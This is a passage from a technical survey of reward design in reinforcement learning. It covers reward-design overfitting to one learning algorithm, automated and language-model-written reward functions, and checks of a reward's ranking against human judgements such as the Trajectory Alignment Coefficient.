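where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit. The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data.

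To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, training the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They used best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Increasing M 500-fold over this range raises √log M by only 40%.

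The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. A line in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels had random errors. √log M fitted the two larger proxies better when the labels had no errors. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies by reinforcement learning. They also chose the number of answers that gave the highest observed gold reward, which a designer can't do without access to the true reward.

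## Reward functions tuned to one learning algorithm

Reward-design overfitting arises when a designer keeps adjusting the reward to suit one learning algorithm. Such adjustment is common. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

### A definition based on training and test data

Booth and colleagues turn their comparison with machine learning into a formal definition. The learning contexts the designer has tested, D₁, correspond to the training data, and the larger collection they come from, D, corresponds to data in general. Write M(r, D) for the average task metric of the policies that agents learn from reward r in the contexts D. Reward r₁ overfits D₁ if there is another reward r₂ with

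M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D).

Suppose a designer's algorithm reaches 90% success with reward X and 80% with reward Y, while three other algorithms average 30% with X and 70% with Y. Over all four algorithms, X averages 45% and Y averages 72.5%, so X overfits the designer's algorithm. If the other three had averaged 30% with X and 25% with Y, those algorithms would simply be worse at the task, and X would still be the better choice.

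The definition doesn't depend on the ranking of policies, so X and Y could meet it even if both rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. It also sets no minimum size for the differences, so a designer who compares enough rewards will almost always find one that overfits. In practice, it matters how often the better reward changes from one learning context to another, and how large the differences are.

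### A gridworld with food and water

Booth and colleagues measured this in Hungry Thirsty, a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. In each of 200 steps, the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

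Every reward function in the experiments consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the task metric in this form and four other rewards that appear in the results:

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best for Q-learning with γ = 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
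| Best for Q-learning with γ = 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Good with γ = 0.8, bad with γ = 0.99 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Good with DDQN, bad with A2C | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first experiment, each number could take one of nine values between −1 and 1. Booth and colleagues removed the reward functions that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes, using discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25. They scored each reward function by the total number of non-hungry steps throughout training, so fast learning counted as well as a good final policy.

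The settings' rankings of the rewards were barely correlated, with a Kendall's tau between 0.04 and 0.12 for every pair of settings. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that two settings rank a pair of rewards in the same order 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Results may differ between discount factors partly because changing γ can change which policy a reward ranks first. Changing the learning rate does not affect this ranking, yet the correlation between results at the two learning rates was only 0.11.

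Noise also lowers a correlation, since ten agents give only a rough average. Measuring this effect would require ranking the same rewards twice in the same context with new seeds. Booth and colleagues checked the most extreme cases with 1,000 further runs each. The reward in the fourth row of the table averaged between 86,653 and 101,922 non-hungry steps with γ = 0.8, but between 4,965 and 20,234 with γ = 0.99. That is roughly 47 steps per episode compared with 6, so individual reversals can be real and large.

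The best reward for γ = 0.99 is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Since every episode lasts 200 steps, this change preserves the ranking of policies. The reward still outperformed the task metric itself, which was also a candidate. The small penalty for hungry steps may help in the same way as the shifted potentials discussed earlier.

### Changing the algorithm

The second experiment used only 107 rewards because training neural networks took 3 to 11 minutes per agent. Experts had written these rewards during the study described below, and all specified the task correctly in easy layouts. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents per reward with each of four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a version of Q-learning with a neural network) and A2C (an actor-critic algorithm, like PPO).

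PPO and A2C were somewhat correlated (0.25), perhaps because they are similar algorithms. PPO and Q-learning had a correlation of 0.13, and the other four pairs had correlations between −0.08 and −0.01. The task metric was the best reward for both PPO and A2C, but in every other pair, the two algorithms had different best rewards.

The last reward in the table shows the most striking difference between algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, it gave an average total of 232,055 non-hungry steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C, or about 46 steps per episode against almost none. The difference shrank when Booth and colleagues trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The new 90% bounds were centred on about 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, and the two ranges still didn't overlap. Some shrinkage is normal for a case picked because it was extreme.

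These results matter for comparing algorithms. Researchers often test a component of an algorithm by removing it and training again on the same reward. If someone tuned that reward with the component in place, performance may drop even if the component is useless with other rewards.

### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues tested whether people overfit rewards in ordinary work by giving 30 researchers and students with reinforcement-learning experience an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. The participants chose the algorithm, its settings and the reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

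Many of the final rewards specified the wrong task. Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each reward and compared its task score with that of a policy computed from the task metric. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% passed in every layout.

One participant's reward of −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 shows why the layout matters. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. Eating earns 1 per step until the agent gets thirsty, which takes about ten steps, so a meal earns about 5 more than drinking would. The agent then walks back thirsty, earning 0.55 less per step than it would by drinking. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the water is between three and nine steps from the food. A three-step walk loses 1.65, so eating still earns more overall. A nine-step walk loses 4.95, which cancels the gain even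 before counting the trips on which the agent gets thirsty on the way to the food and can't eat at all.

Participants often missed such effects because they judged states one at a time. Most (83%) reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and the other two states belonged in between. Only 30% mentioned that reward accumulates over an episode. One participant assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, which made drinking forever the best policy.

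Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one was valid in the easier layouts. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents with standard settings on every reward each participant had tried. They counted the final reward as overfit if an earlier one scored at least 20,000 higher with at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfitted. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

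The 68% figure depends heavily on the threshold of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes, which is only four steps per episode. With three algorithms and about three rejected rewards, a typical participant had about nine chances to exceed it. Luck alone could sometimes have produced a difference that large, since the ten-agent average for the DDQN example was more than 90,000 above the later estimate. The test also ignored the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen, so it doesn't show that the final reward was better with those choices, as the definition requires.

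All of this evidence comes from one small gridworld, where rewards can't depend on the agent's position. A robot's reward may have dozens of terms, which gives the designer more ways to overfit, but we can't infer from a gridworld how often designers of such rewards overfit.

### Testing in contexts the designer did not use

A plot of true against shaped return from one learning context shows how a reward ranks the policies that one learner produced. Reward-design overfitting concerns the policies that other learners will reach, so the plot can't reveal it. The best reward for γ = 0.99 would give a perfectly straight line with any algorithm, including one that learns nothing useful from that reward.

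If a second algorithm fails on a reward tuned to the first, comparing its learned policy with a reference policy suggests that the algorithm is the cause. However, the second algorithm might have succeeded with a different reward that ranks policies the same way.

To detect reward-design overfitting, the designer has to train again in contexts that played no part in the tuning:

1. List the algorithms, settings and environments in which people are likely to use the reward, and set some of them aside.
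2. Tune the reward in the remaining contexts, then stop changing it.
3. Train agents on it in each held-out context with several seeds, and score them by the task metric.
4. Do the same with the true reward alone and with a few rewards that nearly won during tuning.
5. Check whether the rewards come out in the same order as before.

The fourth step is necessary because a low score in a new context may only mean that the context is difficult. If a rejected reward does clearly better in the same context, the chosen reward is overfitted. A designer who then changes the reward needs fresh contexts for the next test, because the old ones have now been used for tuning.

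Booth and colleagues suspect that people who have tried a reward with one algorithm are more likely to change its settings next than to switch algorithms. A held-out set of contexts that varies only the learning rate would therefore miss many failures. New layouts are also useful, because 11 of the 30 expert rewards were valid in the easy layouts but not in all layouts.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a test of this kind on programs that a language model had evolved to improve reinforcement-learning algorithms. A program evolved on one task beat the fixed baseline on six of eight tasks, while another beat it on only two. Fixed mathematical functions transferred well, but running statistics didn't. The paper notes that each source task contributed only one program and later evolution had replaced the program that transferred worst, so the contrast may reflect those particular programs more than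 the tasks they came from.

### Keeping the true reward separate

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions. The first specifies the task and stays fixed. The second helps the algorithm learn, and the designer treats it as one of the algorithm's settings. Researchers can then give each algorithm its own shaping and compare the results on the same task.

Giving the true reward and the shaped reward separately doesn't stop the shaping from overfitting to one learning algorithm, but it lets the next user see which part to retune. If the two rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, overfitting can slow down another learner but can't change which policies are best. If the shaping is a bonus that isn't potential-based, a new learner may also find a loophole that the first one missed.

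*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes the learning algorithm an input to reward design instead of seeking a single reward that suits every learner. A teacher designs a reward, the learner updates its policy, and the teacher designs the next reward.

### Learning how much shaping to use

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, automate part of the tuning. Their method, BiPaRS, trains the agent on

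r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a),

where r is the true reward, f is a shaping reward from the designer, and z is a learned weight that can differ between states and actions. Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to increase the weighted shaped return. The second changes the weights to increase the true return of the resulting policy.

The second update has to estimate how the weights affected the policy. One version of the method bases this estimate on the last policy update. If the shaping reward for an action pushed the policy in a direction that raises the true return, the weight increases; if it pushed the other way, the weight decreases and can become negative.

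Hu and colleagues tested BiPaRS, which learns weights for the shaping reward, on balancing a pole for up to 200 steps. The true reward was −1 when the pole fell, and the shaping reward encouraged pushing in the right direction. With discrete actions, PPO alone reached about 170 steps, while PPO with shaping came close to 200, with or without learned weights. They then reversed the sign of the shaping reward so that it punished correct pushes. Shaping without learned weights kept performance low throughout. With continuous actions, two of the three versions of BiPaRS reached about 180 steps because they had learned negative weights.

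A simpler method with one weight for all states learned faster than BiPaRS in both of these tests. State-dependent weights were better when the shaping was right for one side of the pole and wrong for the other. More flexible weights are therefore worth using only if the quality of the shaping varies between states.

BiPaRS needs a true return that varies between the agent's attempts. In a long corridor where the agent has never reached the goal, the true return is always 0, so BiPaRS cannot tell how to change the weights. Tuning on the true return also means that it is no longer an independent check. Hu and colleagues used PPO throughout. They showed that saved weights helped new PPO agents learn faster, but not that the weights would suit another algorithm. A new user would be safer learning the weights again.

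### Tuning reward and settings together

A designer who tunes the reward and the learning algorithm's settings one after the other may miss the best combination if the best choice of each depends on the other. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, mapped this dependence for the PPO algorithm in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. They varied one reward weight and one PPO setting at a time, with 100 values of each, and trained ten agents per combination. The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed a great deal with the settings, while the best weight for tilting hardly changed. Some weights failed with every value of the PPO setting.

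Automatic searches then tuned only the reward weights, only the settings, or both. Each search had the same budget, equivalent to 133 full training runs for PPO and 80 for SAC, another actor-critic algorithm. The searches scored each policy by a task metric, such as landing time or distance walked. The table gives median results for six combinations of task and algorithm. Lower is better for LunarLander, and higher is better for the other tasks.

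| Task and algorithm | Defaults | Reward tuned | Settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Tuning the algorithm's settings and the reward together gave the clearest gains on Humanoid, where a simulated robot has to walk as far as possible. For PPO, tuning the settings alone helped more than tuning the reward alone, while for SAC the reverse was true. A designer working on a new task wouldn't know in advance which to tune first. On the easier tasks, joint tuning often did no better than tuning only the more useful of the two, but it didn't require good default values for the other.

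Joint tuning deliberately fits the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings. Dierkes and colleagues retrained each winning combination with ten new seeds, which guards against lucky results but doesn't test the reward with other algorithms or settings. Anyone who publishes a jointly tuned reward should therefore include the settings, and anyone who changes the algorithm should repeat the search.

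### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly let language models write reward functions as code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses Eureka, a well-known method, to describe the common procedure. A language model writes eight rewards, and a program trains an agent on each with PPO. The program keeps the most successful reward and passes training statistics back to the model, which writes eight more. In one round on a button-pressing task, the eight agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

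This is faster trial-and-error design, and the problem is usually defined in a way that ties the result to one learning algorithm. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) defines the best reward as the one that leads a given algorithm to the highest score. Even a search that finds the best reward by this definition may overfit to that algorithm.

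The usual final evaluation doesn't test for this either. *MLREF* (2026) runs its search three times, keeps the best reward and retrains on it with five new seeds, again using PPO in Eureka's configuration. In one step, *RF-Agent* (2026) has the language model adjust a reward's parameters to raise the task score, using statistics from agents trained on that reward. If those agents all use the same algorithm, the adjustments may fit the reward to that algorithm as much as to the task.

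The choice of reward can affect an agent's success far more than the random seed does. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the DoorKey task with five rewards written by a language model, using the same five seeds for each reward. Differences between the rewards explained 96% of the variation in success (95% interval 66% to 100%). On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they explained only 7%, though the interval was very wide. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) also finds that the average generated reward fails, so a designer needs several attempts to find a good one.

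In DoorKey, one generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues built a program that warns the language model when the shaped return is high but success is rare. The model used these warnings and a list of common mistakes to revise its rewards, and success rose to 97.6%, compared with 58.3% when the model made a single attempt and 2.3% without shaping.

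These figures may overstate the benefit of revising the reward. When the language models also had the list of mistakes and a full description of the environment for their single attempts, revision gave no statistically reliable gain in any of six tests covering three models and two tasks. The warning also did harm in locomotion tasks without a definition of success. The program recorded a success rate of 0 and warned about every reward, so the language model removed useful terms.

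Wang and colleagues used PPO in every experiment and acknowledge that some failures may come from the interaction between the rewards and PPO. Someone could measure this by keeping their design of five rewards and five seeds, but replacing the seeds with learning algorithms and training several agents for each combination. If the rewards kept the same order with every algorithm, there would be little sign of overfitting to one algorithm.

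*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* finds a related problem in methods for designing rewards. It tests 30 design choices across nine tasks, adding each to up to three existing methods, and only four clearly help. Many of the others came from published methods, so choices that look good in one system often bring no clear benefit in another. The paper also combines a few simple choices into two new methods, which rank first and second over 21 tasks and still lead on the tasks that weren't used in development. This is a proper held-out test of the methods, but it doesn't show whether any single reward works with a new learning algorithm.

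So automated search recreates the conditions for reward-design overfitting, but these studies don't measure how much of it occurs. Testing for it would mean retraining agents on the top three reward functions from a search, with a second algorithm and five seeds each. That would add only 15 training runs to the roughly 80 that Eureka and RF-Agent each use per search in the *MLREF* comparison.

Even that test can only be as good as its task metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trained policies to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, and two of the paper's authors watched the results. Of 67 policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and they judged all 9 unnatural. Two hand-written policies, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, scored about as well. Training with other algorithms wouldn't expose this flaw if the same benchmark reward supplied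 the scores.

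## Testing the ranking when the true return cannot be computed

Many tasks have no reliable task metric. Nobody has an agreed formula for a good car journey, for example. It would have to combine progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, comfort and effects on other people, and Knox and colleagues point out that passengers, manufacturers and pedestrians would weigh these differently. Without a true reward, the designer can't plot the true return or use STARC distances, which compare a reward with a known one. But people can often tell which of two journeys is better, and the designer can check whether the reward gives that journey the higher return.

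### A crash or a parked car

The simplest check is to compute the returns of two episodes that people can clearly rank. If the worse episode has the higher return, the reward is flawed. The designer can do this without training an agent.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten driving publications they studied in detail. Seven of the nine rewards preferred the crash, although one of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The table gives the undiscounted returns for two of the seven and for the two rewards that passed:

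| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town (CARLA simulator) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The CARLA reward pays 1 for each metre towards the destination, so the car has earned 500 by the time it crashes. Wrecking the car costs 0.00002. That penalty would have to be about 25 million times larger before the reward preferred the parked car. Knox and colleagues had to assume trip lengths and speeds for these estimates, but no reasonable change to them would close such a gap. (For the crowd task they print a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the penalty for speed. The value in the table follows from the reward's formula and matches their later results.)

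The same test can expose a loophole. Knox and colleagues suggest taking an episode with some undesirable behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. In the three-cell task with a bonus of 0.5 per step forward, going straight to G gives a return of 1.85, while stepping back once on the way gives 2.00. Comparing these two episodes reveals the problem even if no agent has learned to loop yet.

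### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward that prefers a parked car to a certain crash may still accept far too high a chance of one. To measure this, Knox and colleagues find the probability p of a successful trip at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

In their example, the returns are −5 for staying parked, 10 for success and −10 for a crash. Solving for p gives (−5 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 0.25, so the reward favours driving whenever the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes. If a full trip is 1 km long, the car covers 0.33 km on successful trips for each crash, plus the 0.5 km it drove before crashing. The general formula is

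km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length,

which gives 0.83 km here. A higher number means a stricter reward.

The intersection reward has p = 0.835, so it favours driving even if the car crashes on 16% of its crossings. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, which gives 0.11 km per collision. The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 crash. They took the collision rate of that age group, the highest of any, and assumed that drinking multiplies it by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this. Even under the crowd reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drivers would be acceptable. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the human figures cover all kinds of roads and the crowd task covers 40 difficult metres,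 but this difference seems unlikely to explain so large a factor.

An obvious remedy is to raise the collision penalty. For the intersection reward to match the drunk teenager's estimated rate of about 2,000 km per collision, a policy would have to complete 100,000 crossings per crash to score as well as staying parked. A successful crossing earns 1.8 more than staying parked, so the penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

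The objection is that such a penalty would stop the agent from learning. An agent that crashes once in 1,000 crossings would average about −179, compared with −1 for staying parked. Parking would be the better choice at that skill level, so the agent would stop driving and never get the practice it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think the true reward should be made lenient to prevent it, because a penalty mild enough for a beginner becomes too weak once the agent drives well. They would instead use the temporary shaping described earlier, in which the penalty starts small and grows to its true weight, or start from a policy that already drives fairly well. They leave it to later research to show that an agent can learn to drive this way.

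### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

One pair of episodes gives only a pass or a fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine many pairs into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks the episodes in each pair, and the designer ranks them again by their returns under the reward. Then

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

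where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X is the number that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. This is Kendall's tau with an adjustment for ties, so it again runs from −1 to 1.

The person can also rank gambles over which episode occurs. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This places the gamble above the parked car, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so TAC = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

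The next table varies the return for a crash. The last column leaves out the gamble and uses only the three single episodes:

| Return for a crash | Return for the gamble | TAC with the gamble | TAC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −90 | 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| −200 | −11 | 1 | 1 |

The reward in the top row ranks a crash above a parked car and still has a positive TAC, so a designer shouldn't take a positive TAC as a sign of safety. Without the gamble, the other three rewards look equally good, although they allow very different risks.

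The number of episodes matters too. Muslimani and colleagues computed the TAC of 54 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water gridworld, using 1,200 episodes and then smaller samples. With 12 episodes, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from the full set, so about nine in ten pairs of rewards came out in the same order. With 25 episodes the correlation was 0.93, and with 100 it was 0.98. However, they used task scores to select equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-scoring episodes. A designer without a task metric would have to find a varied sample some other way, for example by recording agents trained for different lengths of time or on different rewards.

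### Choosing and tuning rewards with the score

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose between rewards. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners read a ranking of 12 Hungry Thirsty episodes, supposedly from a domain expert. They then picked the better of two rewards in four rounds under each of three conditions. One condition showed only the rewards, another added their TAC scores, and another added both the scores and a chart comparing the rankings.

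To find out which reward was better, the researchers trained agents on both with three algorithms and a range of settings. Participants chose the better reward 65% of the time from the rewards alone, 93% with TAC, and 95% with TAC and the chart. They rated the workload in those three conditions at 3.19, 1.96 and 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7. They took about half as long with TAC, but that difference was not statistically significant, and it excludes the time an expert would need to rank the episodes.

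The choices were easier than those most designers face. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the worse reward were free of hunger for fewer than 2 of 200 steps on average, compared with 30 to 52 steps for agents trained on the better one. The researchers took the "expert" ranking from the same task metric they used to judge the results. The study therefore shows that people can make good use of an accurate score, but it doesn't test whether human judgements produce an accurate score.

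*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used real judgements and a harder task. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of Lunar Lander clips and chose the better one in each pair. Eleven other practitioners saw 15 of these pairs and tuned eight reward weights to match the researcher's preferences. All of them saw the return of each clip under their current weights, and six also saw the TAC score.

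Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen TAC and 20% if not (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence, because the groups were so small and four of the five designers without TAC scored exactly 0. The individual results also show how loosely TAC predicts success:

| TAC of the final reward | Landed on the pad | Designer saw TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% | yes |
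| 0.76 | 100% | yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | yes |
| 0.73 | 17% | yes |
| 0.68 | 0% | no |
| 0.64 | 99% | no |
| 0.62 | 100% | yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | no |
| 0.42 | 0% | yes |
| 0.41 | 0% | no |
| 0.24 | 0% | no |

The rewards with scores of 0.68 and 0.62 had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and safe landing. The one that failed also penalised engine use, and it penalised tilting more heavily. The reward with a score of 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Its agents may have struggled because the reward was sparse, and TAC doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from.

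### Learning and screening rewards

Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program learn the reward. TAC itself gives such a program little to work with, since it changes only when a pair of episodes switches order. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

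where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the person prefers episode 1 and −1 otherwise, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. As α grows, the average approaches TAC, provided there are no ties.

The usual method, cross-entropy, corrects the reward most strongly on the pairs it gets most wrong, while Soft-TAC barely corrects it on those pairs. If the reward favours the wrong episode by 3 points and α = 1, the gradient with respect to that difference has a magnitude of 0.95 with cross-entropy and 0.01 with Soft-TAC. The smaller gradient helps when the person made a mistake, but it also means that Soft-TAC may never correct a reward that is badly wrong about an accurate judgement.

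Muslimani and colleagues prove that labelling errors don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof assumes that α grows without limit and that some available reward fits all the correct labels. Their experiments used α = 1, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Standard reward |
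|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

The difference between the two methods was statistically significant only in Gran Turismo 7, a racing game. In that game, the program learned a single weight, for progress along the track, from pairs that the researchers had ranked by lap time. In the other three tasks, the standard reward gave much better policies than either learned reward.

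*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses TAC to choose which rewards to train agents on. Training a full-strength agent takes about ten days on a powerful graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. A language model writes a batch of rewards, and a second model, which takes video as input, compares the trained agents. The method uses those comparisons to screen the next batch and trains agents only on the rewards with the highest TAC.

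Ma and colleagues compare average reward per step instead of return because their recordings differ in length. That makes sense for a long race, but it can rank complete episodes differently than return does. For example, an episode that earns 10 in 10 steps has a higher average than one that earns 15 in 30 steps, but a lower undiscounted return.

### From episodes to policies

If a reward ranked every possible gamble between episodes from the same starting states as a person does, it would also rank all policies as that person does, since each policy amounts to such a gamble. A test on a few recorded episodes can't establish that a reward meets this condition, because it covers only the behaviour in the sample. Both user studies also compared single episodes rather than gambles, so they can't show how much risk is acceptable under a reward.

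When the true return cannot be computed, we can still partly test a reward's ranking by describing whole policies and judging which is better. Knox and colleagues imagine one taxi service that always stops halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. A reward for the share of the route covered gives both an average of 0.5, but they would prefer the second service.

Chance can also make a reward that keeps the ranking of policies fail a comparison of single episodes. In the earlier example of the slippery floor in cell A, the designer added 0.1 for reaching B and subtracted 0.4 for a slip, which left the ranking unchanged. An agent that slips once and then goes straight to G has a true return of 0.81 and an altered return of 0.50. An agent that deliberately waits two steps before going to G has a true return of 0.73 and an altered return of 0.81. A person would prefer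 the first episode, but the second has the higher altered return, even though both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

Different starting states also cause false alarms, because potential shaping can reverse the order of episodes that start in different states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that TAC is guaranteed to stay the same under every potential only if the items in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. Their proof assumes that episodes never end. The shaped return of a clip that stops partway includes an extra term for the potential of its last state, so the designer should compare complete episodes from the same start.

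A designer should repeat Knox and colleagues' undiscounted test with the discount factor used in training, because discounting can change the ranking. Suppose a car earns 0.1 per step for 200 steps and then crashes, with a penalty of 50. Its undiscounted return is −30, which is worse than 0 for staying parked, so the reward would pass the undiscounted test. With γ = 0.99, the penalty shrinks to 6.7 and the return is about +2, so training would favor the crash over staying parked.

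Human judgements limit how high a reward's TAC can be. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can agree with more than two of the three preferences, so the highest possible TAC is 0.33. A majority vote can produce such a cycle even if every voter is consistent. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward scores only about 0.8. The designer can roughly estimate how high a score to expect by asking people about some pairs twice.

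TAC also counts every disagreement equally. Twelve episodes make 66 pairs, so a reward that gets only one pair wrong scores 0.97, even if that pair is the crash and the parked car. Any comparison that the reward must get right therefore needs its own pass-or-fail test.
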